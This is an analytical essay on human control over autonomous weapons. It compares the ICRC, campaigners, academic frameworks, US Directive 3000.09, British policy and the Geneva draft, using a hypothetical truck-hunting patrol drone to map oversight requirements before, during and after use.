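The people in the targeting process may have less control than its phases suggest. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets, and an American system, Maven, that can automate parts of the targeting workflow. Ekelhof warned in 2018 that software that determines what analysts see could influence the choice of targets at least as much as a weapon does. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* treats the spreading of decisions across people and networked systems as a basic operational,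 ethical and legal problem in its own right. Distributed control is reassuring only if the people who share it can still question what the software gives them, and this applies even to an ordinary bomb if software put its target on the list.

### Fixed targets and searching weapons

The most damaging reply concerns what planners know when the weapon is deployed. Roorda distinguishes two kinds of target. Some are specific objects that staff have already examined, such as a particular vehicle at a known location. Others are known only as members of an approved category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. When a force finds a target of the second kind, it normally collects more information and obtains approval before attacking, a process called dynamic targeting.

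The compound belongs to the first kind. Suppose the launchers leave it before the bombs arrive, and the force sends the patrol drone to hunt for them along the road. The council may have approved mobile launchers as a category and the commander may have approved the drone's flight, but nobody will examine the particular truck that the drone attacks. The drone carries out something like dynamic targeting without the approval that usually comes with it. Ekelhof's pilot did not need to know much because others had studied the exact place where the bombs would land, whereas nobody has studied the drone's target.

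The difference grows with time. If a bomb takes one minute to fall, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can cover about 800 metres between release and impact. If the drone searches for two and a half hours before it attacks, the same bus can cover 125 kilometres. Planners can study who is within 800 metres of a compound, but they cannot know who will be on a road that evening when the traffic may come from 125 kilometres away.

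The comparison with older munitions holds for bombs and shells aimed at a fixed place that staff have examined. Little can change during a short flight, so planning and command supply most of the control anyone could reasonably want. The comparison would hold equally for an autonomous weapon with a very short flight over ground that planners had just observed.

This view is less secure for defensive guns and missiles. A ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming objects over open sea is unlikely to fire at anything its crew did not expect, so limits set in advance may be enough. Such limits are less reliable where other aircraft share the sky. In 2003, a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F-18.

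Drones that search for enemy radars fall in between. A radar signal is a fairly distinctive sign of a target, which makes it easier to predict what the drone will attack, but the signal does not show who is standing beside the radar when the drone arrives.

The comparison fails for a drone that spends hours looking for trucks on a road that civilians also use. Roorda's own standard supports this conclusion, because it requires the commander to judge how the situation could change before the attack. A commander who cannot judge that would have to shorten the flight, close the road, choose another weapon or not launch the drone.

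## The view that a human must be able to supervise and stop the weapon

When a commander cannot foresee the traffic on a road, someone can still watch the drone and call it off if a bus appears. People who hold the third view would make this supervision a condition of using such a weapon. Verdiesen assumes that nobody can intervene after launch, but advocates of supervision see that as a design choice, which a treaty could restrict or forbid.

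The best-known advocates are the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a 270-organisation campaign that Human Rights Watch helped to found. The ICRC's president told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric 2026). The three agree on much, but it is less clear whether they agree on what to do about a weapon that nobody can supervise.

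### The duty to call off an attack

Existing law requires attackers to call off or pause an attack, if feasible, once they realise that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this duty to weapons that select their own targets.

The ICRC treats each strike by such a weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, although lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On this reading, the officer who launches the patrol drone must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, anywhere in its search area and at any time during its three-hour flight. The duty to call off an attack would presumably last for the whole flight. The ICRC infers from this duty that advance instructions "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient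 precautions".

But the duty covers only what is feasible, so gunners do not break the law by failing to stop a shell they have already fired. For weapons that nobody can switch off, the ICRC relies on a separate duty to choose the means of attack that will best spare civilians. If either of two drones could destroy a radar, but an operator could stop only one of them, the commander may have to use the one that can be stopped. So even on the ICRC's reading, existing law favours weapons that people can stop but does not ban the others.

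### The ICRC's prohibitions and limits

States disagree about which limits existing law already implies, so the ICRC wants a treaty to spell them out. Some delegations in Geneva have opposed wording that does not appear in existing law. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet the challenges of this century.

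In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) describes the aim as preventing the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not banning them all. The ICRC would prohibit any weapon whose effects its users cannot understand, predict and explain, because using one would be "tantamount to blind firing". The prohibition would probably cover weapons that keep learning after activation, and some swarms.

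The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises their hands may look to a sensor much like one about to fire. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and Cameroon treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. A fighter can also go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing.

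For all other autonomous weapons it proposes a combination of limits. The table applies them to the patrol drone.

| Limit | What the ICRC proposes | The patrol drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of target | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Could attack purpose-built rocket launchers, but not ordinary trucks that soldiers have borrowed |
| Situation | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Could not fly unless the force closed the road |
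| Area and duration | Limits on both | Would probably need a smaller area and a shorter flight |
| Scale | A cap on the number of attacks, among other limits | Might carry out one attack and then return |
| Supervision | A person can supervise effectively, intervene in time and deactivate the weapon, "to the maximum extent feasible" | Would need a working data link and an officer with time to watch |

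The limit on targets follows from the need to judge every possible strike in advance. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian truck is one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

Limits on area and time reduce what the commander has to foresee. A crude measure of this is area multiplied by time, though a crowded square kilometre is much harder to predict than an empty one. If the drone searches a square of 10 by 10 kilometres for three hours, there are 300 square-kilometre-hours in which something unexpected could happen. Limiting the search to a square of 2 by 2 kilometres for 15 minutes reduces that to one.

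The limits are a separate requirement from supervision, but they also help with it, because the smaller square is easier to watch. Supervision alone would not make the original patrol acceptable to the ICRC. With civilians on the road, the drone would have to stay on the ground even if an officer watched all of its video.

According to the ICRC, armed forces already follow many of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and in almost every case an operator watches in real time and can intervene. But many of these weapons are fixed in place, so current practice is better evidence that people can supervise defensive guns than that they can supervise distant drones. The practice is also changing. The ICRC reports military interest in swarms and in a wider range of targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the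 next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield in Ukraine.

The draft treaty elements in Geneva contain only part of this package. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but objects that it does not ban targeting people and no longer restricts targets to objects that are military by nature. The review conference that November ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

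### The campaigners' case

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's concern begins with the period after activation when the weapon can apply force to a target (*Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General*, 2024). Experts from the ICRC and SIPRI (2020) also worry that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

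Human Rights Watch (2026) wants any treaty text to guarantee that people can deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and that only a human can change its targets and other mission parameters. The second guarantee matters because an off switch alone would not prevent a drone from extending its own search area. Even if the data link held throughout the flight, the officer could end up supervising a different mission from the one they had approved.

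The campaigners also have reasons beyond compliance with the law of war. Stop Killer Robots complains that the Geneva talks have concentrated on legal compliance and risk playing down the wider importance of human control over force. Its policy calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "even when used with human control", because they reduce people to sensor data, which it calls dehumanising for soldiers and civilians alike. Giving the operator an abort button would not meet this objection.

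The campaign's argument about accountability is weaker. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) holds that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This seems too strong if it means control during the flight. Wood's thermostat owner was at fault for a setting chosen in the morning, and a court could likewise blame a commander who sent a truck-hunting drone over a busy road. Blame is harder to assign for mistakes that nobody could have foreseen at launch.

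### Three jobs for human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to work out how much human control each weapon needs, starting from the jobs that control has to do. They reject any single rule for all weapons. They criticise the Dutch approach as too permissive, but also argue that a ban on all autonomy would outlaw defences that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome.

A person must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have found image-recognition software that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which a human observer would be unlikely to do. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a supervisor could still catch some of the weapon's mistakes.

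Human control must also secure **accountability**. To convict somebody of a war crime, a court generally has to establish intent or knowledge. If a drone destroys an ambulance because of a bizarre recognition error, the commander can plausibly say that nobody could have predicted it, and the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each say that they played only a small part. The state could pay compensation, but that would not replace punishing individuals. If an officer had approved the target, a court could examine what that officer knew, but it would make little sense to blame an officer who had only three seconds to answer and no time to find anything out.

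The third job is **moral agency**, which means that a decision to kill must come from someone capable of making a moral decision. The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that an armed robot following its algorithms does not disrespect its target, just as a lion does not disrespect the prey it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this treats killing as a matter of checking whether a target is legitimate and leaves out the value of the life at stake. If moral agency is required, an abort button is not enough, because a supervisor who watches a drone select somebody and does nothing has not clearly decided that this person should die.

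### Five levels and the rules for choosing between them

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It runs from the most human control to the least.

| Level | Division of work | The patrol drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The officer finds a truck on the video and fires |
| L2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The software marks three trucks and the officer picks one, or none |
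| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The drone picks a truck and waits for a yes |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | The drone attacks the truck unless the officer stops it |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | The drone attacks the truck, and the officer finds out later |

The largest practical difference is between L3 and L4. If the officer looks away or the data link fails, a drone at L3 does not fire, but a drone at L4 continues its attack unless its designers have programmed it to stop. Only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous in the usual sense, because at the other levels a person chooses or approves every target.

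If-then rules match a weapon and its setting to a level. The "if" part has three elements:

- what the weapon is for, including whether it attacks or defends, whether staff know the targets in advance, and whether it targets people;
- where it operates, and especially whether civilians are present;
- how it works, including whether it loiters, learns or acts as part of a swarm.

The "then" part states the level of control the law would require. The default is L1 or L2. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, but only if the lower level of control still did all three jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest L3 for known targets that staff have already examined, since the operator then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. They would allow L4 only for weapons that defend against objects. L5 would be unacceptable unless the weapon's area and time of operation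 were so limited that a person had in effect chosen the target.

L1 and L2 rule out autonomous target selection, so these rules effectively ban autonomous weapons by default. States would have to negotiate exceptions one at a time.

### A ship's gun and a drone in a town

A gun that protects a warship from missiles fits the exception for L4. It is used only for defense, fires at objects rather than people, and operates on the open sea, where there is little else to hit. It does not loiter or learn. The exception allows it to select and fire at missiles while a crew member supervises it and can stop it. The gun would also meet the ICRC's limits.

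The supervisor has only a small role as a fail-safe here. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 2 kilometres in less than seven seconds, which leaves hardly any time to judge whether the gun has made a mistake. The crew can switch the gun off when a friendly aircraft is due, or stop it after a wrong shot, but most of the protection against mistakes comes from the empty sea and the narrow type of target. If the ship enters a strait beneath a civilian air route, the setting no longer fits the exception, and under the default rule somebody would have to choose each target within those seven seconds. Unless states wrote another rule, the ship would lose much of its defence in the place where a mistake would do the most harm.

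Suppose a drone searches a town for enemy fighters. L5 is ruled out because the drone is an offensive weapon, targets people whom nobody has identified in advance, and loiters among civilians. L4 is also ruled out because the drone is not defending against objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept L3 against human targets only in settings such as a desert or the high seas, where there are no civilians and the person approving the attack can check whether someone is wounded or surrendering. In the town, the drone may at most suggest targets, and a person must choose among them.

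At that point it is no longer an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have much the same result. Stop Killer Robots would support that ban, but its objection to processing people through sensors might also apply to a drone that only listed people for an officer to choose from.

### Speed and the radio link

The ICRC answers the objection that supervision makes weapons slower by arguing that buying a fast weapon does not excuse its user from precautions that a slower one would have allowed. If another weapon could do the job and leave time for someone to intervene, the law may require the commander to choose it.

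This answer works well when a slower weapon is available. The RAF's Brimstone missile originally searched for targets by itself, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version, so that a person could choose the target. But the ICRC accepts that "feasible" depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations. A commander whose opponent had faster weapons could argue that waiting for a human was not feasible, and this would clearly be true when a missile was seconds from hitting a ship.

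Amoroso and Tamburrini see a benefit in the delay. If people set the pace, opposing autonomous weapons are less likely to start an unintended conflict by reacting to one another too quickly. This is a good reason for states to slow down together but a much weaker one for a state to slow down alone, which is presumably why people who hold this view care so much about a treaty.

Supervision may also be impossible because an enemy has jammed the radio link, and the ICRC requires it only as far as it is feasible. A weapon that its user cannot supervise and stop must have an effective mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves the purpose for which it was launched. States set a precedent for this in a 1907 convention, where they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them.

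The ICRC's wording is looser than that precedent in one respect, because the backup depends on the weapon's military purpose rather than on the loss of the link. Suppose an enemy jams the patrol drone ten minutes after take-off. The drone still has a military purpose, so it could search unsupervised for another two hours and fifty minutes before it shut itself down. A rule that the drone must stop attacking as soon as it loses contact would close this gap, but armed forces would probably resist it because an enemy could then disarm the drone by jamming it.

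The word "feasible" is also a problem, because a force that expected jamming everywhere could claim that supervision was not feasible anywhere. Only the limits on targets, place and time would then protect civilians.

### Whether strict limits can replace supervision

The clearest example of the disagreement within this view is a drone with no data link that searches an empty stretch of desert for enemy radars for half an hour and then destroys itself.

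The ICRC could accept this drone if supervision was not feasible and its effects were predictable. Under their 2022 advice, the Dutch advisory councils AIV and CAVV would probably ban it as a weapon without human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also reject it, unless limiting it to half an hour over that desert was narrow enough that a person had in effect chosen the radar as the target. They criticise the ICRC for not setting a strict default, because a weapon not covered by the ICRC's two prohibitions could still operate with some autonomy.

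It is less clear whether the campaigners hold this view. Human Rights Watch called in 2025 for a ban on weapons that "inherently operate without meaningful human control". That might include any weapon without a link, but the examples that Stop Killer Robots gives are weapons whose area or duration people cannot limit, or whose mission could change without human approval. The desert drone does not fit either description. But Human Rights Watch also wants people to be able to deactivate or neutralise an autonomous weapon, and a timer may not satisfy that requirement.

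If the desert really is empty, a supervisor would have very little to do, and the ICRC's position seems reasonable. But nomads may have camped beside the radar since the last survey without the commander knowing. A supervisor with good video might see them in time, whereas a timer would make no difference. The choice therefore depends largely on how reliably commanders can tell that an area is empty and will stay empty. A rule requiring a data link would also be easier to verify, because inspectors could look for one on the weapon, while compliance with limits on place and time depends on how a force behaves in each operation.

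The history of landmines offers some support to each side. In 1980 and 1996 states adopted restrictions on mines, which came to include fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they could stay active. Most states then decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997, but they did not ban anti-vehicle mines.

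## What existing rules and frameworks require before, during and after use

Supporters of supervision and of strict limits both want new rules, but armed forces already have rules about autonomous weapons, and scholars have proposed requirements for human control since at least 2015. Sorting these rules and proposals by phase and layer can test Verdiesen's finding that the governance block is empty during deployment, and that the socio-technical block also becomes empty once the weapon is autonomous.

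Whether a requirement applies before, during or after use depends on whether those phases are defined by the mission or by the weapon, and on whom the requirement binds. An engineer who has to build an off switch does so years before the flight. An operator who has to watch the weapon works during the flight, as does an official who has to check that the operator is watching. Many texts require an off switch but do not require anyone to watch the weapon.

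### Three academic frameworks

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre identify three components of meaningful human control, based on how people control existing weapons. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. The second is that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The third is that engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

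The officer who sends out the patrol drone could satisfy all three components before take-off. None of them requires contact after launch, although some weapons might need a data link to count as effectively controlled. This is unsurprising, because the framework is based on existing weapons, most of which can't be recalled.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for the campaign group Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes divide control into three layers: before a war (*ante bellum*), during it (*in bello*) and after it (*post bellum*). They write that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability.

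"In bello" adds a third time period, the war, which can last for years and includes everything from the first planning meeting to the end of a drone's flight. A state could therefore satisfy this layer with decisions that people make before launch, except for the potential for timely intervention, which makes little sense unless somebody can still affect the weapon. But that potential is only a capability, and an operator who never looked at the screen would still have it.

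Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) has five facets. For the patrol drone, they would work roughly as follows:

- **Awareness:** the officer understands how the drone works, where it fails and what the road is like.
- **Weaponeering:** the officer picks a suitable weapon and settings.
- **Context control:** the officer limits the area and time, or has the road closed.
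- **Prediction:** the officer can forecast what the drone will do under those conditions.
- **Accountability:** somebody answers for the result.

The first four mainly apply before launch. Context control could continue during the flight if soldiers kept traffic off the road for three hours, but they would be controlling the surroundings, not the drone.

Only Roff and Moyes clearly call for a measure that applies while a weapon is in flight, and none of the three frameworks assigns an institution to monitor an attack. Verdiesen's empty governance block therefore fits the earlier scholarship well.

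### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is one of the most detailed national policies. The department first issued it in 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. It would class the patrol drone as autonomous because the officer has picked a type of truck rather than particular trucks.

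Most requirements in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons apply before use. The armed services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, write doctrine and train operators. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Lawyers also review the weapon at each stage. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need.

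A few passages do concern a weapon in operation:

- A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". This binds designers and testers, who have to provide enough confidence that the weapon will behave this way.
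- The operator's interface must "provide transparent feedback on system status" and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This also binds designers.
- For weapons that use AI, the department must build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This binds the department and its engineers, but leaves open who should notice the behaviour and how quickly they must respond.
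- People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This binds commanders and operators, including while the weapon is running, but it contains no specific duty to watch.
- Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must use each weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. This binds the command throughout a mission.

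The first passage is the most important for a weapon that nobody is watching. If wind carries the patrol drone out of its search area, the drone has to break off or ask for instructions. But if a bus pulls up beside the target inside the area, the passage helps only when the officer's limits cover nearby civilians and the drone can detect them.

The directive lists jamming among the possible causes of failure and requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures to an acceptable level. Another weakness is that it does not make a working data link a condition for attacking. Unless a commander adds that condition, a jammed drone that stays within its other limits could apparently go on attacking trucks.

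### Supervision as an exemption

The Department of Defense defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. It does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised, but it exempts some that are from the senior reviews. To qualify, a weapon must attack objects rather than people, and must defend crewed vehicles, occupied bases, or remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles already on operations. For crewed vehicles and bases, the exemption covers defense against attacks that leave little time to react or come in large numbers.

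A ship's gun supervised by a crew member would qualify for the exemption, but the patrol drone would not, even if its makers added an override, because it goes out to find targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a similar exemption for supervised weapons that defend against objects. But they would forbid most other autonomous attacks, whereas the directive allows them if senior officials approve.

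All these weapons must still meet the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive is unclear about what level is appropriate and who decides. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within a weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun at sea and a drone over a road need different supervision, but without criteria an outsider can hardly show that a particular level was too low. Human Rights Watch also notes that the 2023 version replaced "shall" with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had not intended a change.

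### Monitoring weapons in service

The directive does require one form of institutional monitoring. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to identify and address changes in the environment, the data a weapon receives and how people use it. The military services and the department's testing officials must also watch for changes that require new tests.

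Suppose a local company buys a fleet of lorries that look like rocket carriers. This monitoring could reveal that the drones had begun to confuse the two, and engineers could then retest the drones and correct their software. The directive also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct such behaviour. But all this might take days or weeks, so it would not stop a drone from attacking one of the lorries tonight. The monitoring therefore provides some of the governance needed over the course of a mission, but none in the time a weapon takes to act.

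Monitoring after deployment may also be patchy in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring but are not formal rules.

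Ten of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so these answers do not show how often monitoring is missing. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. NPR reports that the office that helps manage education about the guidelines had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

Congress provides a check from outside the department. Under recent defence laws, the defence secretary must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also notify Congress of changes to the directive and of any waivers of its reviews. An annual report could reach Congress during a long mission, but it would cover flights that had already ended.

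### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. In July the online journal Just Security still described the update as pending, and the January 2023 version appears to remain the latest public text. It is unclear whether the defence department has finished a new one.

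The memorandum itself requires the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "controllable", meaning that people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". This binds the agencies and, through them, designers. If officials apply it strictly to weapons, it could require a data link and a way to intervene during operation. They could also read it more loosely and count correcting the software after a bad strike as corrective action.

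The White House also wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore build an off switch into the patrol drone, but not a secret one for its own use.

Some proposals for the update would extend the rules to earlier stages of an operation. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon apply the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS proposes treating the software-driven "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Both proposals address Ekelhof's concern that software can influence the choice of targets long before anyone launches a weapon, but they would do less to improve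 oversight in the hours after launch.

### Britain's alternatives

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide it either by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operational parameters in advance.

An officer could therefore comply by watching the patrol drone throughout its flight, or by setting its area, targets and time limit and then leaving it alone. Only the first method provides oversight in the "during" block. The policy binds the ministry and the people who develop and use its weapons, but it does not create a general duty to supervise. The Dutch ministers took a similar position that year.

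A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is closer to the American directive. Endorsing states agree to adopt safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and like the directive, it calls for this ability but does not require anyone to be ready to use it.

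### The Geneva draft and the November decision

International law already imposes duties in two of the three phases. Before use, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful. During an attack, people must call off unlawful strikes where feasible, but this duty does not expressly require them to remain able to stop a weapon.

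The Geneva expert group's rolling text would add to these duties if states adopted it. The 2025 version centres on the standard of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would bind states, which would have to pass its requirements on to designers, commanders and operators. It also covers limits on targets, area and duration; testing, training and legal review; and responsibility and accountability.

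The standard could apply while a weapon is in operation, but a state could argue from the term "context-appropriate" that judgement before launch was enough. The draft is somewhat stronger than the American directive because it requires "control" as well as "judgement", while the directive requires only judgement. But in 2026 Human Rights Watch was still asking for its guarantees on deactivation and mission changes, so campaigners evidently did not think the general standard secured either.

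The Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, did not adopt the draft as law. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the convention's 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. They settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate".

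The parties left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The parties also have not decided which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. The conference president told AFP that the coming talks should work this out.

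The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Reuters reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that some observers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. So far, the decision has not changed anyone's duties while a weapon is in flight. Even a binding treaty might not change those duties much if states kept the 2025 wording and read "context-appropriate" loosely.

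### From policy to purchase

A requirement to supervise a weapon has little effect unless someone writes it into the plans for building the weapon. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether American policy makes this likely. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software.

They invented a programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, who makes the final decision. For comparison, they invented a conventional programme that plans fuel-efficient flights. They then took both through the planning stage, recording which documents a team would have to write and which policies would guide it.

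They rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. Guidance is explicit if it contains something a team can act on directly, such as an order, a named role or an event that triggers a decision. It is partial if it is relevant but too general for different teams to apply in the same way.

Only testing was rated explicit for the targeting programme. The other four areas were rated partial: data, cybersecurity and traceability, management over the software's lifetime, and human oversight. On human oversight, the policies offer useful guidance about accountability, intended uses and the ability to govern a system, but the pathway has no standard review point or criteria requiring a team to show that it followed this guidance. On lifetime management, Lugo and Davis found a related gap: the policies only partly specify when declining performance should lead to retraining,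 and monitoring of weapons in service would depend on that kind of trigger.

The ratings are one person's judgements about an invented case, so they cannot show how often real programmes neglect oversight. They also cover only planning. More importantly, the study's list of principal documents does not include Directive 3000.09. That directive requires senior officials to verify the operator's interface, training and procedures before a non-exempt autonomous weapon is fielded, which supplies some of the missing review points.

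The finding is more relevant to software that recommends targets to people. The directive classifies a weapon that points out potential targets to an operator as semi-autonomous if the operator still chooses among them, and it exempts such weapons from senior review. A team building one could therefore finish planning without having to pass a standard check on whether the operator would have the time and information to disagree with the software.

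### A standing oversight layer

In most of the military texts, the person who uses a weapon is also expected to notice its mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates these two roles. Its framework covers AI in any high-risk setting and grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains people whose separate role is to monitor the task and intervene when necessary, along with their own technology and organisation. In a hospital, for example, the software used to detect bleeding in brain scans and the doctors who use it are in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits their decisions is in the oversight layer.

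The framework divides oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time overseers can stop or correct a single output before it does harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. For the patrol drone, these might be an officer who can call off a strike, engineers who study the errors from a month of flights, and an inspector who can ground the fleet.

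The American monitoring regime is a form of systemic oversight. Legal reviews and senior approvals provide much of the compliance oversight, although they mostly come before use. The directive requires a way to switch off an AI weapon that misbehaves, but it does not assign a separate person to watch for misbehaviour. Gaube and colleagues would consider this a serious omission, because they define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must choose and train particular people.

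Their framework also makes it easier to see that oversight can continue during the task. A standing layer has no break at launch, unlike the phases of the nine-block framework, so its designers have to consider what the overseers can do while the weapon is in the air.

That does not make the overseers effective. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that a poor design can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Someone overseeing a drone with no data link would be in that position during the flight. The framework is also general, so it offers a way to organise oversight of weapons but no evidence that armed forces could make it work in combat.

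### How full each block is

The table groups the main requirements by phase of the weapon's use (before, during or after), using Verdiesen's block numbers. A requirement to build a capability appears under the phase in which people or the weapon would use that capability.

| Block | Academic frameworks | US Department of Defense and Congress | International law, Britain and the Geneva draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
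| 1. Governance, before | Checks before a war | Two senior reviews and legal reviews | Article 36 legal review |
| 2. Governance, during | Nothing specific | Monitoring of weapon types in service, but not of a particular flight | Nothing specific |
| 3. Governance, after | Accountability | Annual reports to Congress | Provisions on accountability in the draft |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Informed decisions, training, prediction and limits on context | Training, doctrine and procedures | Limits on targets, area and time |
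| 5. Socio-technical, during | Potential for timely intervention | "Appropriate care", with an override required only for some exemptions | Duty to call off an unlawful attack if feasible; real-time supervision as a British option |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Accountability of users | Little in the directive itself | Human responsibility in the draft |
| 7. Technical, before | Design and testing | Realistic tests of hardware and software | Testing |
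| 8. Technical, during | Reliable and transparent technology | Stop or ask for input; show status; allow deactivation | Deactivation in the 2023 declaration |
| 9. Technical, after | Transparent technology | Auditable technology, data collection and reprogramming | Little specific |

Every group of texts has substantial provisions for the period before use (blocks 1, 4 and 7). The American directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check.

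Existing rules cover blocks 3 and 6 reasonably well if we include those outside weapons policies. The directive contains little about who is accountable for a strike, but military justice and the law of war cover this for all weapons, as the Dutch after-action reports show. Block 9 is covered less well, because the directive requires auditable technology but the other texts seldom specify what a weapon must record.

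Block 8 is better filled than block 5, though it relies heavily on one country's policy. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request human input when it cannot stay within its limits. In block 5, people must take care and must call off an unlawful attack if they can, but the texts generally let a state choose a weapon that nobody can supervise. Block 5 is thinly filled, so Verdiesen goes too far in leaving it empty for autonomous weapons in general.

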